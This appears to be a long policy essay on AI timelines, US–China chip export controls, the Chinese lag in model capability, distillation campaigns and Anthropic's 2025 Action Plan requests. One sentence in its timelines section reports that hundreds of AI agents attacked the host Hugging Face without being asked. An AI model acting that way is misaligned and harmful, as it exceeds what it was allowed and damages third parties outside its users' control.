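METR also gave reasons for doubt, listed in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index behind the estimate uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, as Bot Mutiny notes. Anthropic's employees reported in quick polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if staff do, say, 55 percent of their work 12 times as fast, the company as a whole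 may go only twice as fast.

Readers cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the missing evidence matters because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in appearing to progress quickly.

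AI did worse in a smaller independent test. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, and the original researchers rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, but its results fit METR's finding that models are weaker at judgement than at execution. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. According to Freedom Bunker's hostile article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote on 30 November that today's AI could not yet build its successor without people, but might soon.

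The remaining properties are harder to assess. METR's and OpenAI's tasks take place inside computers, so they show little about how well AI can run a laboratory or a factory. Amodei expected the computers used for training to be able to run millions of copies of a model by about 2027, but no developer publishes a count. Copies can already work together, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

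Powerful AI as Amodei defined it has not arrived, and Anthropic's forecast of late 2026 or early 2027 will probably prove too early. The forecast was still better than it looked in 2024, when many people would have dismissed the idea of an AI that could work alone for two days. An error of a year or two would matter little for most purposes, but it would matter a lot to a government that had built its policy on 2027.

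### What other forecasters expect

METR's report persuaded some forecasters that powerful AI is very near. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to 12 months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi calculated that fully automated AI research was less than a year away, based on a naive extrapolation. He recalled that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

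OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That company target is close to Amodei's latest dates. In July 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus collectively estimated that a "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028 and a fully general one, which must also have robotics skills, in October 2032.

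Specialists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026) gave much later dates. Their median was 2050, assuming artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, and forecasters with strong records said 2047. The survey required AI to outperform the great majority of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas Amodei requires a higher level of ability, but only in most fields. If AI lagged in a single occupation, that would delay the survey's date but not his. The institute thinks its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

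These forecasts differ mainly over whether success on checkable tasks will carry over to work that needs judgement. If it does, a few more doublings of METR's time horizon would bring the systems Amodei describes. Otherwise, AI could keep breaking records in mathematics and coding for years while people still choose the problems and reject many of the answers.

### What if powerful AI is ten years away?

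Some of Anthropic's requests would make sense even then. Mythos Preview can already find and exploit software vulnerabilities, so governments have reason to test models for cyber risks now. Model weights are already valuable enough to steal, which justifies better security at AI companies. Job statistics cost little to collect and would be useful under any forecast. The case for using AI in federal offices depends on whether today's tools save time.

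Other requests depend on powerful AI arriving soon. If it were due in 2036, a target of 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 would be far too hasty. Amodei's proposed speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. If AI cannot replace human researchers for another decade, the wait would delay useful work for little gain in safety. Anthropic's hope of locking in a lead in 2026 would also make less sense, because China would have ten years to catch up.

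If powerful AI arrives late, chip controls would still be useful, but for a different purpose. A chip sold to China in 2026 could help train powerful AI in 2027, but will be obsolete by 2036. A lithography scanner sold today could help China build the factories and train the engineers that would supply its AI companies in the 2030s. A government should therefore worry most about chips if it expects powerful AI soon, and about the machines that make them if it expects it late. Over ten years, controls on either would also give China more reason and more time to develop its own.

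## Why would chips decide between a unipolar and a bipolar world?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million to train V3, the model R1 was built on, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls keeping chips from China now mattered more than they had a week earlier. The opposing argument was that the controls had little point if good AI no longer needed many expensive chips.

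### Why cheaper AI does not mean fewer chips

Amodei's argument starts from three patterns in AI development. One is the scaling laws. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent.

Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power. In Amodei's example, a method that doubles efficiency lets a company solve 40 percent of the tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million. Most such gains are small, around 1.2 times, but a few are as large as tenfold. His team estimated in 2020 that better algorithms made training 1.68 times as efficient each year, and in 2025 he guessed the figure was about four, counting better hardware as well. Companies put the savings into better models. With twice the efficiency, a company that has $100 million still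 spends all of it, and its model would solve about 66 percent of the tasks instead of 60.

The third pattern is that companies sometimes find a new kind of training to scale. Until 2023 they mainly trained models on more text. In 2024 they began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason in steps, and they were still spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore build good reasoning models cheaply for a while. Amodei expected this to end once they were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on reinforcement learning.

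DeepSeek's $6 million looks less surprising given these patterns. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, 9 to 12 months earlier. If costs fall fourfold a year, an equally good model should have cost a quarter to a third as much by then. He judged V3 to be worse by a factor of about two, so one-eighth of Sonnet's cost would have been normal. If Sonnet cost $40 million, a figure he did not give, an eighth would be $5 million, slightly less than DeepSeek reported.

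The result depends on Amodei's guesses about a competitor. If costs had been falling only twofold a year, the expected price would have been about $10 million and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend. But a Chinese AI engineer's rebuttal of the essay, in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, also described DeepSeek's success as the expected next step, achieved through very good engineering. He disagreed with Amodei about the policy and thought export controls could change the pace of the race without deciding who wins.

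The $6 million also paid for only one training run. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion, which Amodei guessed was between a third and half of what a major American AI company had.

### The fork

Because companies put savings into better models, Amodei expected spending on the best ones to keep rising until AI is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. He forecast that building such AI would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He did not explain how he estimated the number of chips. He wrote that several American companies would certainly have that many, so the question was whether China would too.

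If China gets the chips, both it and the United States have powerful AI and the world is bipolar. If it doesn't, only the United States and its allies have powerful AI and the world is unipolar, at least for a time. Amodei thought the unipolar world might last if AI that builds better AI helped those countries keep their lead.

He did not expect a bipolar world to stay balanced. Even with equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and it has a large industrial base. It might then take the lead in everything, not only in AI.

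Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He argues that China is good at inventing technology but poor at spreading it. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite large Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba. He also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its military and civilian industries. This is good evidence against the claim about military focus, but weaker evidence about factories, because a country can be slow to adopt office software and still make many drones.

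The industrial argument creates a different difficulty for Amodei. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a view on which military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If that view is right, China's factories would help it in a bipolar world and also protect it in a unipolar one. Amodei's argument requires that factories decide the contest when both sides have equal AI but matter much less when one side is ahead. That is possible if the lead in AI is very large.

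The choice between a unipolar and a bipolar world also leaves out other outcomes. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* objects that American companies sell AI to the military too, and that countries could choose not to turn it into a weapon. China could also end up with hundreds of thousands of chips instead of millions. By Amodei's scaling argument, a country with fewer chips would reach the same level later, so the number of chips would determine how long the unipolar world lasts.

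### How long would the lead last?

A simple illustration shows how a lead in chips turns into a lead in time. Assume that a model's ability depends only on effective compute, meaning the computing power that goes into training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The leader has *k* times as much as the follower, and its effective compute grows *g*-fold each year. The follower is now where the leader was *L* years ago. Over those *L* years the leader's effective compute grew by a factor of *g* to the power *L*, which must equal *k*. Therefore:

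*L* = ln *k* / ln *g*

Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. If computing power for training grows fivefold a year and methods do not improve, the lag is *L* = ln 11 / ln 5 = 1.49 years, or about 18 months. That is in the middle of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in. If methods also become three times as efficient each year and both sides learn them, the yearly growth factor *g* is 15 and the lag falls to about 11 months.

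Faster progress shortens the lag because the follower reaches any given level sooner. It also means that each month of lag corresponds to a larger gap in effective compute. At 15-fold annual growth, a 12-month lead requires 15 times the follower's effective compute, and a 24-month lead requires 225 times.

The ratio of 11 covers all compute, while the formula needs the ratio in training, and the follower can change that. The table keeps *g* at 15 and uses invented factors of three:

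| Illustration | Effective ratio in training | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides know the same methods and split their chips the same way | 11 | 11 months |
| The leader keeps secret methods that make its training three times as efficient | 33 | 15 to 16 months |
| The follower distils the leader's models and needs a third of the compute | 3.7 | 6 months |
| The follower uses three times as large a share of its chips for training | 3.7 | 6 months |
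| The follower does both | 1.2 | 1 month |

A country can therefore have far fewer chips and still be only slightly behind in its best model. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts China's lag at two to three months. But a follower that uses most of its chips for training has few left to run the trained model. If the United States could run 50 million copies of a powerful model, a country with an eleventh of the compute could run about 4.5 million.

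Theft could cut the lag to the time it takes to copy a file. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a common five-level security scale on which only the highest level would keep out a determined major state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching level five would take much longer than a few months. A stolen model would still need chips to run on, so theft weakens the case for a unipolar world more than the case for controlling chips.

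### Does a lead compound?

The lag in the formula is constant because both sides grow at the same rate. Amodei's durable advantage requires the leader to keep growing faster. In January 2025 he said this was possible. Anthropic was more confident in May 2026, arguing that the extra experiments a company can run with more chips add up to a durable lead as AI does more of the research.

Suppose automated research raises the leader's growth from 15-fold to 45-fold a year, and the follower gets the same boost when its models reach the level at which the leader got it. That happens about 11 months later. By then the leader's advantage in effective compute has grown from 11 times to about 29 times, and it stays there. The lag is still 11 months, because the follower goes through the same stages after the same delay.

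AI that improves AI therefore widens the capability gap between the two sides, but it does not necessarily put the follower further behind in time. That lag would grow only if the follower got a weaker boost than the leader. This is plausible if the follower has fewer chips, since automated researchers and their experiments both run on chips. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to diminishing returns, which would make each further advance at the frontier harder, while a follower can learn from work already done. They regard the question as open.

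The gap in ability between rivals may matter more than how many months one is ahead. They suggest that very advanced AI might defeat a rival with much weaker AI but give little advantage over one only slightly behind. Fast self-improvement would strengthen Amodei's argument, because an 11-month lead would then mean a larger gap in ability.

### Are export controls "the only thing"?

Amodei called well-enforced export controls "the only thing" that could keep China from getting chips on that scale. He did not expect Chinese chips to compete soon. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but he considered this almost irrelevant because the critical period would end by 2030 at the latest.

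He also thought smuggling could not fill the gap. At DeepSeek's reported prices of about $20,000 per chip, a million chips would cost $20 billion. He argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide even $10 billion. Since then, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. One case of that size is well below the $10 billion he thought hard to hide, but several would come close to it.

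Chinese companies also don't need to smuggle chips if they can rent them abroad. Amodei told ChinaTalk that renting worried him less, because a government can cut off rented chips at once, while a company that owns chips can keep training new models on them. But he said that a company would keep the models it had already trained after being cut off, and that renting would have to stop eventually. A little over a year later, Anthropic listed the use of foreign data centres among the main ways Chinese developers keep up.

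Money may also limit how many chips China can get. Anthropic itself says that Chinese AI companies lack the revenue and capital to pay for the compute they would need. The Chinese government could pay instead, but if money is a real constraint, export controls are not the only thing keeping millions of chips out of China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, made the more defensible claim that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

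The controls also have to work. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, that requires stopping large-scale smuggling and preventing Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC from offering a viable Chinese alternative. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests the controls may even speed up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently.

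Amodei replied that DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than its American rivals, so scarcity was not the main reason for its innovations. This answers the claim that controls backfired with DeepSeek, but it also means that DeepSeek was a poor test of what controls can do. Anthropic later made the better argument that companies with more chips can also find efficient methods, and can use any that Chinese companies publish.

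### Would China wait?

A country about to fall permanently behind could try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect this to happen. They argue that a powerful AI project threatens other states whether its owners keep or lose control of it, so rivals have a reason to disable it before it succeeds. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

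The attacks could escalate. Spies would first break into the phones and internal messages of an AI company's researchers. Saboteurs could then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, which the company might not notice because training runs often go wrong anyway. These could be followed by open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, in the worst case, by missile strikes. Burying a data centre would protect it from some of this, but construction would take three to five times as long, and a rival could sabotage the site before it opened.

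Hendrycks and his co-authors think this threat will deter both countries from seeking a monopoly, and they do not think the United States should try to be the only country with capable AI. They still support export controls, mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states.

Their argument is awkward for Amodei because effective controls strengthen China's motive to attack. China may hope to catch up if it can buy chips, but otherwise its options are theft, sabotage or accepting its position. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that preventive war becomes more likely if the leading side cannot credibly promise not to use its AI for domination.

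Judging by history, open attacks seem less likely than covert ones. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack happened. Bombing an American data centre would risk nuclear war. AI also improves gradually, so there may be no clear moment when Chinese leaders would have to act. Covert sabotage has a precedent in Stuxnet, the computer worm built to damage Iran's uranium enrichment. A similar operation would probably delay an American project and shorten the lead without ending it.

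Amodei did not discuss pre-emption in the DeepSeek essay, but he told ChinaTalk that he thought parity was dangerous too, because neither country would dare to slow down for safety. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. He preferred export controls to faster American development because they widen the gap without using up that time. Those six months would use up more than half of the 11-month lead in the illustration.

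### Military dominance and everyday benefits

In a footnote to the DeepSeek essay, Amodei wrote that he wanted to prevent China and other authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them the benefits of powerful AI in science, medicine and quality of life.

Chip controls cannot make that distinction, because the same chips can run a model that designs medicines and one that designs weapons. China could still receive the benefits by using American models or by buying products that those models help create. Anthropic bans users in China from its own models. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned from China, according to Chhabra. China could therefore benefit from Anthropic's models only by buying products such as new drugs.

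The footnote's offer is also broader than that of the entente strategy three months earlier, because everyone should benefit without conditions, while the entente strategy offered these benefits only to countries that supported the coalition. Chinese leaders choosing between sabotage and waiting would have to judge which of the two offers an American government would honour once it was far ahead.

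## How far behind is China, and have export controls caused the gap?

In 2026 the best Chinese models were about four to nine months behind the best American ones, depending on the test. Yet China's largest maker of AI chips produced only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Anthropic attributes this mismatch to smuggling, rented data centres and distillation. If Chinese companies keep up mainly through good engineering, closing those channels would widen the American lead by less than Anthropic hopes.

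### Counting the months

Evaluators measure the lag by giving many models the same tests, finding the earliest American model that did as well as a given Chinese model, and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

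Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. It at first put the best open-weight models three months behind, and in May 2026 it put the lag since January at four months. These figures only approximate China's lag, because the comparison includes American open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, and leaves out closed Chinese ones, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, from hacking to mathematics, and combined them with a method that examiners developed for comparing students. The method gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

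*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, every additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

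DeepSeek reported that V4 matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them used tasks that developers could not easily have trained on. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on public mathematics tests. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

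CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so results from another government are useful. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The lag in 2025 had been six to ten months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, also published in July 2026, put the model four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall.

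Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. The best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. These were preliminary results on a few benchmarks, but they suggest that a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. American models had improved unusually sharply at hacking that April.

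In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking.

| Evaluator | Model | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | General | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models from any country | General | 4 months on average |
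| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The highest recent estimate comes from a journalist, Sayem Ahmed, who suggested in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months after new American restrictions in the autumn of 2026.

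### Why some headlines put the gap near zero

Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). In March, Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent in October.

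These percentages compare scores, and a small difference in score can take many months to make up. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 ten days later, a difference of 5 percent. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 146.8 in April, seven and a half months before DeepSeek's model came out. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch subtracted 100 points from every score, the same two models would be 14 percent apart.

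Public benchmarks probably understate the gap too. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post by the makers of the private benchmark WeirdML, found that public benchmarks understate the lag of open models by almost half. It cautions that some of the difference may come from hosting companies running the open models badly. Release dates also hide some of the lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the gap to account for this.

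For everyday work, though, the gap may hardly matter. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder said he would just use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

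### The gap in chips

Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives the same figures, on the assumption that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, after 800,000 in 2025, which was already double the highest public estimate.

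The true share is therefore probably lower. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, researchers estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

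Huawei's output is only part of the compute that Chinese companies use, because they also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. The 11-fold American advantage that Anthropic cites is a forecast that depends on stricter controls. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compared the leading companies' current compute. According to ChinaTalk, IFP found that the American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even with rented chips included.

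IFP calculated that a 16-fold advantage should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the real lead at about half that, six and a half months.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled chips are a large part of China's supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations point to almost 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. The $2.5 billion Supermicro case would account for about 125,000 chips at $20,000 each.

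IFP's figures of 16 times the compute and 13 months imply that the effective compute behind the best models grows about 13-fold a year. At that rate, and using Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips, China would be about two months further behind without those chips. It would be one month further behind using the low estimate and four using the high one.

Renting cannot explain why Chinese companies do better than IFP's ratio predicts, because the ratio already includes rented chips. It may explain why the ratio is not higher. In the autumn of 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres renting computing power to Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters then reported that Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, had delayed releases because it had fewer advanced chips, and Bloomberg reported that Asian data centres had spare capacity. These reports are fairly direct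 evidence that access to American chips limits Chinese progress, although the delay concerns one company.

### How much does distillation explain?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of harvesting Claude's answers. According to LawAI, a legal think tank, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, reports that OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns around the same time. In September Anthropic reported a campaign by Alibaba, with 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and other long tasks.

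These counts come from the companies' own records, which outsiders cannot check. But Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* draws on papers that Chinese researchers published between 2024 and 2026. Some describe how to distil the step-by-step reasoning of American models, and others describe how to avoid detection. The papers confirm that the practice exists but do not establish how much it helps.

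IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, which by the same arithmetic is as useful as having four times the chips. IFP had little evidence for this, such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model. Its estimate also attributes the whole difference between the expected and observed lead to distillation, and none of it to talent, stolen secrets or any other cause.

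Independent researchers are more doubtful. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher of open models, looked at what the three companies had used Claude for and called the impact "very mixed". Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that training on a strong model's answers is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress, as do several leading Chinese companies.

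The February figures give the doubters some support. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges. DeepSeek and Moonshot together accounted for only about three million, although they made the models that CAISI rated as China's best, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring. However, the number of exchanges doesn't reliably show their value, and Anthropic could count only those it noticed.

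Lambert also objects to the term "distillation attacks". In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he supports stopping companies that break into American services, but he fears the term will discredit a technique that universities and businesses need. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, uses "adversarial distillation" to distinguish the abuse from ordinary use, and notes that OpenAI sells distillation tools to its own customers.

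Efforts to block distillation now offer a better test of how much it helps Chinese developers. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use software to detect harvesting. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation had been putting Chinese models six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, they should now fall noticeably further behind. Distillers can still get some data, because Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and developers who use Claude for coding still see the code it writes and the tools it uses.

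### The advantages of coming second

A company that is behind can save money without distilling the leaders' models. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies can read published research, buy training data for much less than the American companies paid a few months earlier, and avoid methods that others have already found useless. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with limited public information.

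Staying close behind the leading developers still takes skill. French developers can read the same papers as Chinese developers and face no ban on Nvidia's chips, but in May 2025 Mistral Medium 3, from France's leading AI company, scored 134.9 on Epoch's index. Alibaba's Qwen3 had scored 139.4 the month before. This is one comparison, and both scores have wide margins of error, but it suggests that access to chips and American ideas is not enough to keep up.

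Chinese models are also cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that an attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Low prices may reflect efficient engineering, but they could also reflect thin profits or subsidies.

I doubt that anyone can divide the months neatly between these causes, because they depend on each other.

 Harvested answers are of little use to a company without good engineers, and good engineers achieve less without chips to train on.

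### Did export controls create the chip gap?

Export controls clearly account for part of the gap. AI Frontiers argues that limits on chipmaking machines since 2018 have kept China a marginal chip producer. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's weakened H20 chips before sales stopped in April 2025. They evidently wanted more chips than China could make.

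A lack of money is another cause of the gap. Epoch found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes China's shortage of compute to both the controls and a lack of capital. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have more chips, but probably still far fewer than their American rivals.

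Critics argue that the controls make China self-sufficient sooner and deprive American companies of a large market. DeepSeek is moving its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Once Chinese programmers are used to CANN, Nvidia may find it hard to win them back, even if Washington lifts the controls.

Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls and that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. The early start shows that Beijing wanted independence, but not that Chinese companies did, and many kept buying American chips for as long as they could. China could also be moving quickly towards self-sufficiency even as Huawei falls further behind. In CFR's generous scenario, Huawei's chip output grows fivefold in two years while its computing power falls from 5 to 2 percent of Nvidia's.

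A ban on chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on chipmaking equipment and memory limits how many chips it can make for them. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against chip controls that come with weak controls on equipment. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues that enforcement is also weak, because officials cannot track chips at scale and America's allies have often had looser rules.

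### What evidence would settle the dispute?

Since January 2026, American rules have allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to China case by case. IFP (2026) estimates that sales could reach a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. If Chinese companies bought the H200 in bulk and ordered less from Huawei, that would support the critics, because it would mean the earlier ban had been sending Huawei business. If Huawei's orders held up anyway, Beijing's drive for independence would look like the main reason for them.

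Huawei's production is a second test. If it stays near 1 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2028, as Epoch forecasts, Anthropic is right that self-sufficiency is a distant threat. A share of 10 percent would mean the controls on machines and memory had failed.

The effects of chips and distillation are harder to separate, because the United States restricted rented chips at about the same time as American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. Losing rented chips should weaken models in every skill at the companies that relied on them. Stronger defences should weaken models mainly in coding, where the known distillation campaigns concentrated, even at companies with plenty of chips. Evaluators could look for both patterns in 2027 if they use unpublished tests, which companies can't train for.

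## What did Anthropic ask of the 2025 US AI Action Plan, and what did it get?

Three days after his inauguration in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan. The White House asked the public for suggestions in February, and Anthropic sent a ten-page response on 6 March. The White House released the Plan on 23 July.

### The request for comments

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited comments on a plan to sustain American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back private companies. It listed 20 possible topics, including chips, energy, privacy and export controls. Respondents had until 15 March, could send at most 15 pages, and had to agree that the government could reuse their text without naming them.

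NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, counted 10,068. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, found that about 755 came from organisations. More than 9,000 came from individuals, nearly all of whom worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work.

*Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reported that Anthropic was among the first technology companies to publish its submission. The company tailored the submission to the Trump administration. Amodei's essays argue for a coalition of democracies, but the submission is about American dominance and hardly mentions allies. It also praises Trump's efforts to expand the energy supply and credits his first term with starting the chip controls.

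### Six headings

Anthropic divided its requests into national security and prosperity. Three headings concerned security:

- **Testing.** The government should keep the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, and give it and other agencies the staff, tests and classified computers to examine powerful models. Anthropic wanted compulsory testing only if evidence showed critical risks to national security.
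- **Export controls.** Washington should restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, act against smuggling and give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money for enforcement.
- **Lab security.** AI companies and intelligence agencies should share information about threats, and officials should write security standards for the data centres where companies train and run models.

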